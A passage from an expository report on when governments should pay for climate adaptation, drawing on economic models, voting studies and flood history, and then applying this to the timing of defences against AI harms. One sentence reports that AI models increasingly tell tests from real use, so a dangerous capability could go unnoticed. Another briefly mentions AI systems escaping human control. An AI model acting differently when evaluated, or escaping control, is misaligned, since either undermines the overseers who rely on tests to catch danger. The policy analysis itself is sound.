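With ten possible regions, the last dollar spent on each region's wall has to prevent $10 of damage, because nine of the ten walls will be useless. The last dollar spent on a warning service that covers five regions has to prevent only $2. Reactive spending has to meet the same standard as under certainty, because the government spends the money after learning where the disaster is.

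The planner still builds some protection in every region that might be hit. Each region gets less than it would if the planner knew the disaster would hit there, but Lecocq and Shalizi show that total spending can be higher or lower. For example, suppose the disaster would do $100 million of damage, and spending x million dollars on a region beforehand reduces this to 100 ÷ (1 + x) million. If the planner knows the region, the best plan is to spend $9 million there. If any of ten regions is equally likely to be hit, the best plan is to spend about $2.2 million in each, or $22 million in total, and damage is still higher than when the planner knows the region. For a disaster that would do only $12 million of damage, total spending instead falls from about $2.5 million to under $1 million.

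Mitigation reduces damage everywhere, so not knowing where damage will occur doesn't weaken the case for it. For the world as a whole, this uncertainty favours mitigation and reactive spending over protection built in advance, such as walls. A single country can't count on the rest of the world to cut emissions more, so Lecocq and Shalizi expect it to rely more on reactive spending. This works only if reactive measures can replace the missing protection. Measures that depend on earlier preparation, such as training a rescue team, will also achieve less without it.

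Another weakness of reactive spending is that the government needs the money at the moment of the disaster, and a severe flood can destroy part of the tax base that was supposed to pay for the response. Lecocq and Shalizi therefore suggest a rainy-day fund, which a government fills in good years and can spend wherever the damage occurs. The fund has to hold safe investments that it can sell quickly, so the money earns less than it would in other uses.

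They calculate that, with a discount rate of 5% and an average return of 2%, the last dollar of reactive spending would have to prevent $1.58 of damage after 20 years and $2.37 after 50 to make up for this. These figures use an approximation that is poor over long periods. Compounding a steady 2% return gives about $1.79 and $4.26, which makes the case for holding money for 50 years much weaker. The fund also does little against a disaster in its first years, and governments may be tempted to spend the money on something else.

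### Learning from research and learning from disasters

Research can reduce uncertainty before any harm occurs. *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2007) examines whether governments should do less now because they will know more later. For mitigation, there are arguments on both sides. Governments might cut emissions at great expense and then learn that the danger was small. But if they delay and then learn that the danger is severe, they can't take back the gases already in the atmosphere.

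Adaptation weakens the second argument. A government that learns too late that it should have cut emissions can still protect people from some of the damage, so the mistake does less harm. Ingham and colleagues therefore find that when adaptation is available, the prospect of learning is more likely to favour less action now. They reviewed the numerical studies and found that learning had only a small effect on what governments should do today, although this may reflect the choice of models.

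The result depends on whether adaptation can substitute for mitigation. A later paper, *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013), finds that it generally can. If mitigation becomes cheaper, governments should do more of it and less adaptation. The exception is when mitigation also makes adaptation cheaper, as it might if slower warming gave farmers more time to change their crops.

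People also learn from disasters. *Mitigating Disaster Risks in the Age of Climate Change* (Hong, Wang and Yang, 2023) models a society that doesn't know how much global warming increases the frequency of weather disasters. As experience changes the society's beliefs, the best amount of adaptation changes too. Adaptation in the model combines protection by individual firms with public spending. The paper applies the model to flooding from tropical cyclones.

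Suppose a town thinks its yearly chance of a major flood is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. If a flood comes this year, the probability that the higher figure is right rises from 50% to 75%. If ten years pass without a flood, that probability falls only to about 40%. One flood changes the town's beliefs more than ten quiet years do because a flood is three times as likely with the higher figure, while a quiet year is almost equally likely with either.

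A council that raises its wall after a flood may therefore be responding sensibly to new evidence about the next one. France's heat plan could be an example. Hong and colleagues have some indirect evidence that people learn this way. Their model can account for how disasters affect company valuations, interest rates and the extra return investors demand for holding shares.

In *Mitigating Disaster Risks in the Age of Climate Change*, adaptation is also worth more to a society that learns than to one that doesn't. This is compatible with the finding that learning favours less action now, because Hong and colleagues measure how much society gains from being able to adapt, while Ingham and colleagues ask how much it should do before the evidence arrives. Research can provide that evidence without loss of life, whereas a society that waits for disasters to reveal the risk has to suffer them first.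 That may be acceptable if each disaster is small compared with all those still to come, but if the first is the worst, the evidence comes too late to prepare for it.

### A sudden event at an unknown date

*Preparing for catastrophic climate change* (Tsur and Withagen, 2011) models a country facing an abrupt event that will permanently reduce its income. The country is too small to affect the climate. It knows the yearly chance of the event but not when it will come. Protective capital reduces the loss only if it is in place before the event.

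For a country whose economy isn't growing, they derive a condition that shows whether any protection is worthwhile:

s ÷ (1 − loss)^η × h ÷ (ρ × (ρ + h + δ)) > 1

Here, s is the income that the first dollar of protection would save each year after the event, and "loss" is the share of income that the event would destroy without protection. The yearly chance of the event is h, depreciation is δ, and the pure rate of time preference is ρ. The number η measures how much more a dollar is worth to people when they are poorer.

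The second half of the formula gives the value today of one dollar a year forever, starting when the event happens. The protection wears out while the country waits for it, which reduces this value. The first half adjusts for the country being poorer after the event, when each dollar saved is worth more.

Suppose the event would destroy 20% of income, ρ is 3%, δ is 2% and η is 1. The table shows how much the first dollar of protection would have to save.

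| Yearly chance of the event | Income that the first dollar must save each year after the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.22 |
| 1% | 14 cents |
| 5% | 5 cents |

Faster depreciation raises the requirement. For an event with a 1% chance each year, the requirement is 14 cents at 2% depreciation and 34 cents at 10%. If the event would destroy almost all income, some protection is always worthwhile, because even a small remaining income would be extremely valuable.

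This planner has no reason to wait for evidence. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is known and constant, so a decade without one teaches the planner nothing new, and once one happens it is too late to prepare for it. According to *Preparing for catastrophic climate change*, investment begins at once in most cases, but a country that already has far more protection than it needs should let some of it wear out first.

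Tsur and Withagen find that a growing economy should always eventually invest in protection, up to the point where more would have no effect. This result depends on protection having a fixed price while the damage grows with the economy, an assumption also built into AD-WITCH. If the price rose with income, as it does in AD-DICE, growth wouldn't make protection more affordable and the result might not hold.

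In *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change* (Tsur and Zemel, 2015), the planner can also make the event less likely by cutting emissions. The event can recur, and protective capital reduces the damage each time. In the paper's numerical example, the best long-run plan uses both, holding greenhouse gases at about 53% of their maximum and protective capital at about half of its maximum.

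When Tsur and Zemel then double the effect of greenhouse gases on the yearly chance of an event, such a mixture is no longer optimal. The only long-run outcome their conditions allow is zero emissions and no protective capital. This extreme answer follows from their assumption that the risk disappears when the greenhouse gases do. The world has already warmed, so a real government can't remove the risk so completely. But the example shows that a greater danger doesn't always call for more adaptation if the danger itself can be prevented.

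### Catastrophic risk in WITCH

A version of WITCH has the same feature. *Advancement report on adaptation and damage functions in the WITCH model* (Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna, 2013) adds a catastrophe that would cost each region 25% of its output. Its probability rises with temperature and reaches 16% at 3°C. Each region has its own planner, who knows this probability and looks after only that region.

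| | Without catastrophic risk | With catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | 84 billion tonnes | 58 billion tonnes |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.6°C | 3.3°C |
| Adaptation spending overtakes mitigation spending | By 2050 | After 2085 |
| Reduction in total emission cuts when regions can adapt | 48% | Less than 1% |

When the model omits the catastrophe, the planners leave emission cuts almost entirely to others, as in the earlier non-cooperative runs. Adding the catastrophe leads them to cut emissions substantially even though nobody makes them cooperate, but this lowers its probability in 2100 only from 24% to 21%.

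When the damage is uncertain, spending on mitigation rises and spending on adaptation falls. Over the century, Europe spends 57% more on mitigation and 34% less on adaptation, while the Middle East and North Africa spend about 6% more on mitigation and 28% less on adaptation. The mix of adaptation measures hardly changes, and protective capital remains the largest item in Europe.

These results follow from the assumption that adaptation can neither prevent the catastrophe nor reduce its damage. Bosello and colleagues justify this assumption by defining a catastrophe as something beyond society's capacity to cope. Tsur and Withagen instead assume that protection works, and they find that a truly catastrophic threat always justifies building some protection. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a reason for more adaptation if a working defence exists, and for less if it doesn't.

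The planners in this version of WITCH don't learn anything either. The model multiplies the catastrophic loss by its probability and adds the result to the ordinary damage, so at 3°C a 16% chance of losing 25% of output counts as a certain loss of 4%. The catastrophe never happens in the model, and planners never find out that they have escaped it. The study therefore shows how planners should prepare for a known risk, but not whether they should wait for a better estimate of it.

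### When rising damage competes with emission cuts

As damage grows, adaptation can also take money away from mitigation. Economists working with recent versions of DICE had concluded that limiting warming to 2°C was worth its cost, but those versions didn't treat adaptation as a separate choice. When modellers let the planner buy protective capital and reactive measures as well, the planner cuts emissions later, and the 2°C limit is no longer the model's best plan.

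Part of the problem is that DICE fixes the whole plan at the start. In another version, the planner instead follows rules that set emissions cuts and adaptation spending at each five-year step, based on the current temperature, carbon dioxide concentration, size of the economy and stock of protection. The modellers tuned the rules on 100 possible futures and tested them on 1,000. They also gave the planner the goal of staying below 2°C, in addition to the usual goal of maximising welfare.

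For the same cost as a fixed plan, flexible rules greatly reduce both the chance of passing 2°C and how far warming exceeds it. A planner who can adjust adaptation to the damage that occurs wastes less on protection and suffers less damage, which leaves more money for emission cuts in the early decades. The advantage shrinks if governments delay climate action, so in this model flexibility is a reason to start early and keep adjusting.

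### When to build, wait or buy general capacity

Lecocq and Shalizi use their model to sort cases by how much a government knows. If it is confident that damage will come and knows where, it should build protection there. If it is confident about the damage but not the place, it should prefer measures that cover much of the country, such as insurance markets or programmes that help small farmers find other sources of income. If it is unsure about both, reactive spending is more likely to be the better choice.

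This ranking leaves out lead time, which can overturn its last part. In the town example, waiting was right at any probability when the wall could be ready before the floods, but with a twelve-year lead time, a 36% chance was enough to justify building at once. A government that is unsure about a harm should therefore wait only if it expects useful evidence in time to act, or if it can bear the damage in the meantime. The abrupt event in Tsur and Withagen's model meets neither condition.

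General capacity is attractive when the government can't tell which defence it will need. A warning service or a trained emergency team can help in many places, and a completed survey or a ready set of permits lets the government put a specific defence in place sooner. But a measure that covers ten possible locations is a better buy than local walls only if each dollar spent on it prevents at least a tenth as much damage in the place that is hit as a dollar spent on a wall there. Lecocq and Shalizi's formula for measures that cover several regions leaves out this condition because it assumes that they work as well in each region as local protection does.

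The models differ on whether uncertainty should increase or reduce adaptation overall. *The optimal paths of climate change mitigation and adaptation* (2009) uses a two-period model based on AD-DICE, in which the planner is unsure how much the climate will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide and learns the answer later. This uncertainty reduces both mitigation and adaptation. A different extension of DICE treats eight quantities as uncertain and gives many of them a substantial chance of extreme values. In that model, uncertainty increases both mitigation and adaptation.

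They also disagree about whether the option to adapt should delay mitigation. Ingham and colleagues find that it strengthens the case for waiting. But if mitigation is a single large investment, adaptation can bring it forward, because adaptation narrows the range of possible damage and so leaves the planner with less to gain from waiting for more information.

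## What governments and households do before and after disasters

The planner in an integrated assessment model orders a flood wall when its future benefits justify the price, without needing voters' approval. Real governments have to settle budgets and win elections, and many households think about floods only after they have had one. Records show that governments and households rarely build protection when the planner would.

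### How much adaptation follows a disaster

Governments more often act after a flood than before one. Haer, Botzen and Aerts (2019), in *Advancing disaster policies by integrating dynamic adaptive behaviour in risk assessments*, treat this as the normal pattern and cite, among other evidence, a 2012 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Brown, Naylor and Quinn (2017), in *Making Space for Proactive Adaptation of Rapidly Changing Coasts*, describe British coastal decisions in much the same way. They interviewed nine environmental managers in 2014, after winter storms did £20 million of damage to Cornwall's coast, and later held workshops and group interviews with officials. Britain's long-term shoreline plans aren't legally binding, and decisions about land often put jobs and regeneration first. Brown and colleagues argue that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle,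 because officials increasingly accept that the sea is rising and the coast is eroding.

A small set of interviews can't show how common this is, but it points to a kind of delay that the models of uncertainty leave out. Officials who already have the evidence gain no option value by waiting, unlike the town council with its tide gauges.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what developing countries need for adaptation with what they receive in its yearly Adaptation Gap Report. The latest edition estimates the need at about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026). These countries received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public money from abroad in 2024, only about $1 billion more than the year before. In 2025 governments called for this support to triple by 2035, which would cover 20% to 29% of the need after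 inflation.

The gap is only a partial measure of how unprepared these countries are, because the roughly $30 billion excludes what they spend from their own budgets and the $305 billion excludes the private sector's own needs, which could double that figure.

Whether the world is spending less than the best plan would also depends on which plan one picks. UNEP's estimate is roughly $200 billion a year in the 2005 dollars that AD-WITCH uses, close to the $217 billion that the model's planners spend worldwide in 2030 if damage is doubled and the discount rate is low. In the standard run they spend $8 billion, less than half of what developing countries already received from abroad in 2024. It is more likely that this run assumes too little damage in the early decades than that today's spending is excessive.

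Planning is also slow. Of the 25 countries that still had no national adaptation plan, strategy or policy in 2025, 21 had started to prepare one, according to Climate Adaptation Platform's *Adaptation Gap Report Sees Finance Gap in Developing Countries*. Half of those efforts had been under way for seven to ten years. In AD-WITCH, planning and building together take five years.

### What voters reward

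One explanation for why governments act late is that politicians get no credit for protecting people before a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It combined election results from about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

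Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, and the gap between the two grew over time.

| Election | Relief per person, previous three years | Preparedness per person, previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
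| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness column leaves out grants to fire departments, which grew sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and went mostly towards preparing for terrorism. Including them raises the 2004 figure to $3.55.

Preparedness made up about 6% of this federal disaster spending over the whole period. The split is almost reversed in AD-WITCH and AD-DICE, where lasting protection takes roughly 80% to 90% of the adaptation budget in 2035. The comparison is rough, because the models have no category for compensating victims and the federal figures leave out private and purely local works.

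Healy and Malhotra measured how voters responded to disaster spending by comparing each county with itself in other elections and removing nationwide swings. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but they found that voters didn't just reward the most recent spending. Spending in the year before an election won about as many votes per dollar as spending over the previous three years. Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters are indifferent to preparation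 or just prefer to receive money directly.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the view that the public doesn't care about preparation. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. The preference for prevention was still strong in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds.

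People may answer a survey one way and vote another, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. They found eleven that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. This evidence is reassuring but thin, since one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

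Both studies can be right if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas few real voters know about work such as strengthening a levee upstream. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and also cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

Project Impact, a federal programme from the late 1990s, gives the idea some support. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and residents, which made the work unusually visible. Healy and Malhotra report that between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote changed 1.9 points more favourably in the counties with these communities than elsewhere, but they caution that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled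 the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had helped to limit the damage.

An official who funds a levee that few people notice gains little at the next election, whether or not voters would say they support it. This helps explain why governments delay such projects even when they have good forecasts.

### What changes after a large disaster

Disasters can draw attention to preparedness, which normally gets little. In January 2005, experts were already calling the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, after supporters used Katrina to argue for them on the ballot.

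In Healy and Malhotra's county data, relief spending rose with disaster damage, but preparedness spending did not rise measurably. They conclude that only exceptionally prominent disasters move the public and the government towards preparation.

The interest also fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, so the figures exaggerate the drop, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it. Brown and colleagues describe the same pattern on coasts, where a storm creates a brief opportunity to change policy.

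Defences can take decades to build, which is longer than attention lasts after a disaster. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005. A planner in AD-WITCH would have had the same levees working by 1970.

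### What preparedness has saved

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much preparedness spending reduced damage, by comparing damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A simple comparison can overstate the effect, because the money tends to go to places that have just had a disaster, and damage there usually falls afterwards whatever the government does. Once they allowed for past damage and relief, the estimated effect of preparedness shrank by about a fifth.

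The remaining effect was still large. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage by about 0.105%, which comes to $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar over a single four-year cycle. Adding the benefits in later cycles, with interest at 4% and depreciation at 6% a year, they put the total at about $15. That total depends on the depreciation rate, as the timing rule did. The same formula gives about $10 at the 10% rate in AD-WITCH and $28 at the 2% rate of the town's sea wall. The estimate is also statistically uncertain, since the standard error, taken at face value, gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone.

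According to Climate Adaptation Platform, UNEP's 2025 report gives a similar estimate for coastal protection, with each dollar spent preventing $14 of damage.

Both figures are far above the benefit-cost ratios of 1.7 to 3 in the adaptation models, partly because a government that funds only its most urgent projects gets a higher ratio than a planner who also funds less effective ones. In the simple AD-DICE example, the best plan has a ratio of 3. A government that stopped at 45% of that plan's level of protection would spend only 9% of that plan's budget and get a ratio of 15.

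But its next dollar would prevent only $5 of damage. A high ratio can therefore be a sign of serious underspending and still overstate the benefit of further spending. Healy and Malhotra make the same point about their own estimate, which is an average over past projects.

A high benefit-cost ratio also does not show that a government should build now, because a benefit-cost study normally compares building with never building. The town's wall was worth more than five times its cost by that test, but the council still did better to wait if construction took only five years.

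### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

A study from Bangladesh comes closer to testing timing. In July 2020, after a forecast of severe flooding on the Jamuna River, the World Food Programme sent payments of $53 to 22,434 households, according to the study's trial registration (Dercon, Hill and Pople, 2022). It sent the money, worth about two weeks of food, a few days before the flood peaked.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of about 8,900 households in a study registered as a randomised trial. It compares households that a cash programme had chosen to pay with a control group. Families spent most of the money on food and water. Households chosen for payment were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better, had lost fewer of their possessions and had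 borrowed on less costly terms.

In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Pople and colleagues compare households within the same small local area. In that comparison, the effects on children's food, life satisfaction and lost possessions remain clear, but those on adults' food and on borrowing could be due to chance. The researchers also tested other definitions of the control group, which suggests that the study's comparison was less clean than one based on a simple lottery.

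The main result compares early cash with no cash, so it doesn't show that $53 before a flood does more good than $53 afterwards. The study's only direct evidence on timing is that receiving the money a day earlier brought a small further gain in welfare, at the edge of statistical significance. The flood also arrived as forecast, so the results don't include losses from false alarms. Those losses are probably modest for cash, since a poor family can also use the money in a year without a flood, whereas a wall built in the wrong place has no other use.

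The payment is a flow, but it depended on years of earlier work. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* traces the scheme to 2015, when the World Food Programme began preparing forecast-based payments with the Bangladeshi authorities and the Red Crescent. The national flood warning system supplied the forecast. Aid from the same programme reached households 100 days sooner in 2020 than in the 2019 flood. In AD-WITCH's terms, this preparation is specific capacity. It cut the lead time of a reactive measure from months to days, and without it a few days' warning would have been of little use.

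### Early and late flood protection in a simulation

Haer and colleagues used a simulation to compare raising dykes before a flood with waiting until after one, because nobody can run such a trial across Europe. Their model covers river floods in the European Union from 2010 to 2080 and counts only damage to homes. Each year it produces random floods, and governments and households then decide whether to protect themselves.

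The model has two kinds of government. Proactive governments review their dykes every six years and raise them if the benefits exceed the costs. Reactive governments apply the same cost-benefit test, but only after a flood has struck a region. The two differ only in when they apply the test, so the simulation isolates the effect of waiting for a disaster.

Households can seal existing homes against water or build new ones above flood level. Rational households know their true risk. The others, whom Haer and colleagues call boundedly rational, underestimate the risk until a flood comes, overestimate it just afterwards, and return to their original estimate over about six years.

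The table gives the expected yearly damage after 2030 in a high-emission scenario. The first comparison is with a Europe that leaves its dykes at their 2010 height and does nothing else, and the second is with one that raises them just enough to keep the 2010 level of safety as floods get worse.

| Governments | Households | Damage compared with 2010 dyke heights | Damage compared with 2010 safety levels |
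|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Boundedly rational | 35% lower | 35% higher |
| Reactive | Rational | 50% lower | 6% higher |
| Proactive | Boundedly rational | 72% lower | 46% lower |
| Proactive | Rational | 79% lower | 59% lower |

Reactive governments reduce damage, but they leave more than twice as much as proactive governments do, and they fall behind the rising risk. Switching from reactive to proactive protection avoids between €3.1 billion and €6.7 billion a year in damage in 2050, and between €14.4 billion and €18.5 billion a year in 2080, before subtracting the cost of the extra dykes.

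The growth of the savings fits the climate models, in which damage is small at first and then climbs. Up to 2030, getting households to judge their risk correctly reduces damage more in many countries than getting governments to build dykes early, especially in south-eastern Europe. By 2050 and 2080, early dyke-building reduces damage more in most countries. When governments are reactive, rational households account for more than 75% of the risk reduction up to 2040.

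Haer and colleagues also tested whether insurance could change how households behave. A discount for protecting their homes had no effect on boundedly rational households if insurance was voluntary, because people who underestimate a risk don't insure against it. When insurance was compulsory, the discount led these households to reduce their risk by 38% more.

The simulation shows how much can depend on the assumption in AD-WITCH, AD-DICE and AD-MERGE 2.0 that every region builds each worthwhile defence on time. When households are boundedly rational, Europe's reactive governments reduce damage only about half as much as proactive ones. If the rest of the world behaves similarly, these models overstate how much damage adaptation will prevent, and the case for mitigation is stronger than they suggest. The simulation can't show how many governments are reactive, because the modellers assumed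 both kinds of behaviour. They acknowledge that checking the model requires more data on how people respond to risk.

### Dutch flood defence after 1953

At the start of February 1953, a North Sea storm surge broke through the dykes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Within weeks the government appointed a committee whose advice led to the Delta Works, a system of dams, dykes and storm-surge barriers. The first barrier was working by 1958, and the last large one opened in 1997.

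The Delta Works are lasting protection built in response to a disaster, like a sea wall that a council builds the year after a flood. The first barrier took about five years, which is also the lead time in AD-WITCH. The whole system took more than four decades, so a planner who wanted all of it in place before the 1953 flood would have had to start before the First World War.

More recently, the Dutch government has tried to act before another flood. After research identified flooding and fresh water as the country's main climate problems, the government asked a second Delta Committee for advice. The committee recommended a long-term programme with its own fund and commissioner, and the Delta Programme formally began in 2010. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* (Klijn, Kreibich and colleagues, 2015) describes the programme's guiding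 idea as anticipating disasters because that is cheaper than reacting to them.

They also explain why the Netherlands can't rely on water-level measurements to plan its defences. Extreme levels vary so much from year to year that the measurements won't reveal the effect of climate change soon enough. The Dutch are in the same position as the town council that has to order its wall while its gauge readings are still inconclusive.

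The Dutch have acted early without building every defence at once. Their weather institute declines to give probabilities for its climate scenarios, so planners estimate how long each defence will remain adequate, much as Gersonius describes. Klijn and colleagues report that the present approach of maintaining embankments and adding sand to the coast could continue for at least several centuries. Alternatives are worth considering now because some may work better or cost less.

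One country's history can't show that forward planning works elsewhere, and the Netherlands is unusual. More than 55% of its land is prone to flooding, about 40% lies below mean sea level, and roughly 3,000 kilometres of main defences protect most of the area at risk. Dutch voters generally know why dykes matter. Klijn and colleagues worry that centuries of successful adaptation may have biased Dutch thinking, and they looked to neighbouring countries for other approaches. Earlier disasters also contributed a good deal to the country's ability to plan ahead, by leaving it with engineers, institutions and a public used to paying for flood protection in advance.

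## Arguments and models on when to build AI defences

The Dutch can plan their dykes decades ahead partly because they have centuries of experience with floods, but nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI. AI policy also has no established model that, like AD-WITCH, calculates when to pay for defences. People debating the timing rely on general arguments, a few economic models of how quickly society should adopt AI, and measurements of how fast AI is improving.

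The comparison with climate adaptation goes back to Bernardi and colleagues. They break an AI harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise such emails, or plant false documents so that the stolen files are worth less.

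Bernardi and colleagues wanted to help people think of adaptation measures, but give no rule for when to pay for each. They expect adaptation to be harder than for climate change, because AI develops faster and its role in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace. They also point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its effects, so good evidence doesn't guarantee a quick response.

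### The time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner responded to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI models away from terrorists indefinitely. She offered a way to think about how much time there is to build defences. Each new best model costs more to train than the last, but once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

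She calls the gap an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, they could stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic or help water and power companies rework their security. Governments get this warning by watching the best models, so no one has to suffer an attack first.

Suppose it takes three years to overhaul the computer systems of a country's water companies, and the work starts when a leading model first shows that it can break into them. The companies are exposed for one year if attackers get the same ability two years later, and for two and a half years if attackers get it after six months. Toner describes the lag before openly available models catch up as "months or years", so both cases are realistic.

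Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of new capabilities or by forecasting them sooner. For the same reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company first gives access to a few users. Toner thought that by spring 2025 company tests had already given clear warning that models would soon help novices make known pathogens. If such models spread about two years later, a government that responded at once might have had only until spring 2027, too little time for a three-year project.

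Toner concedes that the buffer may sometimes be too short to help. If someone found a technique that made models already in wide use much better at hacking, there would be no buffer. She limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### How much evidence to ask for

A buffer is useful only if governments are willing to act on what they see during it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

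Waiting may not produce good evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added extra safeguards when they released new models, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Others want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate, a position often called "evidence-based AI policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some kinds of risk altogether. They point out that similar language helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They therefore want governments to begin with rules that make it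 easier to find and study AI risks. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the USA could all do substantially more towards them.

The historical comparison shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the evidence on the most severe AI harms is still thin. The proposal to collect evidence first is easier to defend, because it makes sense whether the risks turn out to be large or small.

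A high standard is also easier to justify for restrictions than for defences. If a government wrongly restricts an AI system, everyone who would have used it well loses its benefits, whereas wrongly paying for backup generators at hospitals wastes some money but still leaves the hospitals with generators. This may be why some opponents of strict controls want defences early. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which defends the view that AI is a "normal technology", argues that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into more onerous and less effective measures later.

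### What people learn only by using AI

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to a guest feature in Business & Finance, the signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu, and no discernible pause followed. Economists have since modelled whether slowing AI adoption would be wise. Their models are also relevant to defences, because they show when waiting brings useful information.

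Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many industries can switch to a new technology that raises productivity but may also do great damage. Society learns about the danger over time. In the model, the best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up later. Starting slowly helps because industries that depend on the technology may find it hard to give up.

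Surprisingly, they also find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Suppose, for example, that a disaster would leave an industry stuck with damage that starts at $1 million a year and grows in line with productivity. At a discount rate of 5%, the damage adds up to about $33 million if productivity grows by 2% a year, and to $100 million if it grows by 4%. The benefit of using the technology this year is the same in both cases.

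In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a rule applied equally to every industry helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions in particular industries, could give the best results.

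Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the case for delay depends on how people learn about AI's harms. Some harms may appear only when many people use AI in ordinary life. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. If use is the only way to learn about such harms, people learn nothing about them by delaying adoption. Faster adoption then brings the benefits sooner and reveals the harms sooner, so that governments can respond.

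The same example can support both conclusions. A school district is considering an AI tutor that would bring benefits worth $10 million a year. There is a 40% chance that the tutor would also do $30 million of harm a year, perhaps by leaving pupils unable to work on their own. The expected loss in the first year of use is $2 million. The table gives the total value of each choice at a discount rate of 3%, assuming that a year is long enough to learn whether the tutor does this harm.

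| How the district learns the truth | Can it stop using the tutor? | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| From studies elsewhere, whatever it does | Yes | $198 million | $200 million |
| From studies elsewhere, whatever it does | No | −$69 million | $200 million |
| Only by using the tutor | Yes | $198 million | $0 |
| Only by using the tutor | No | −$69 million | $0 |

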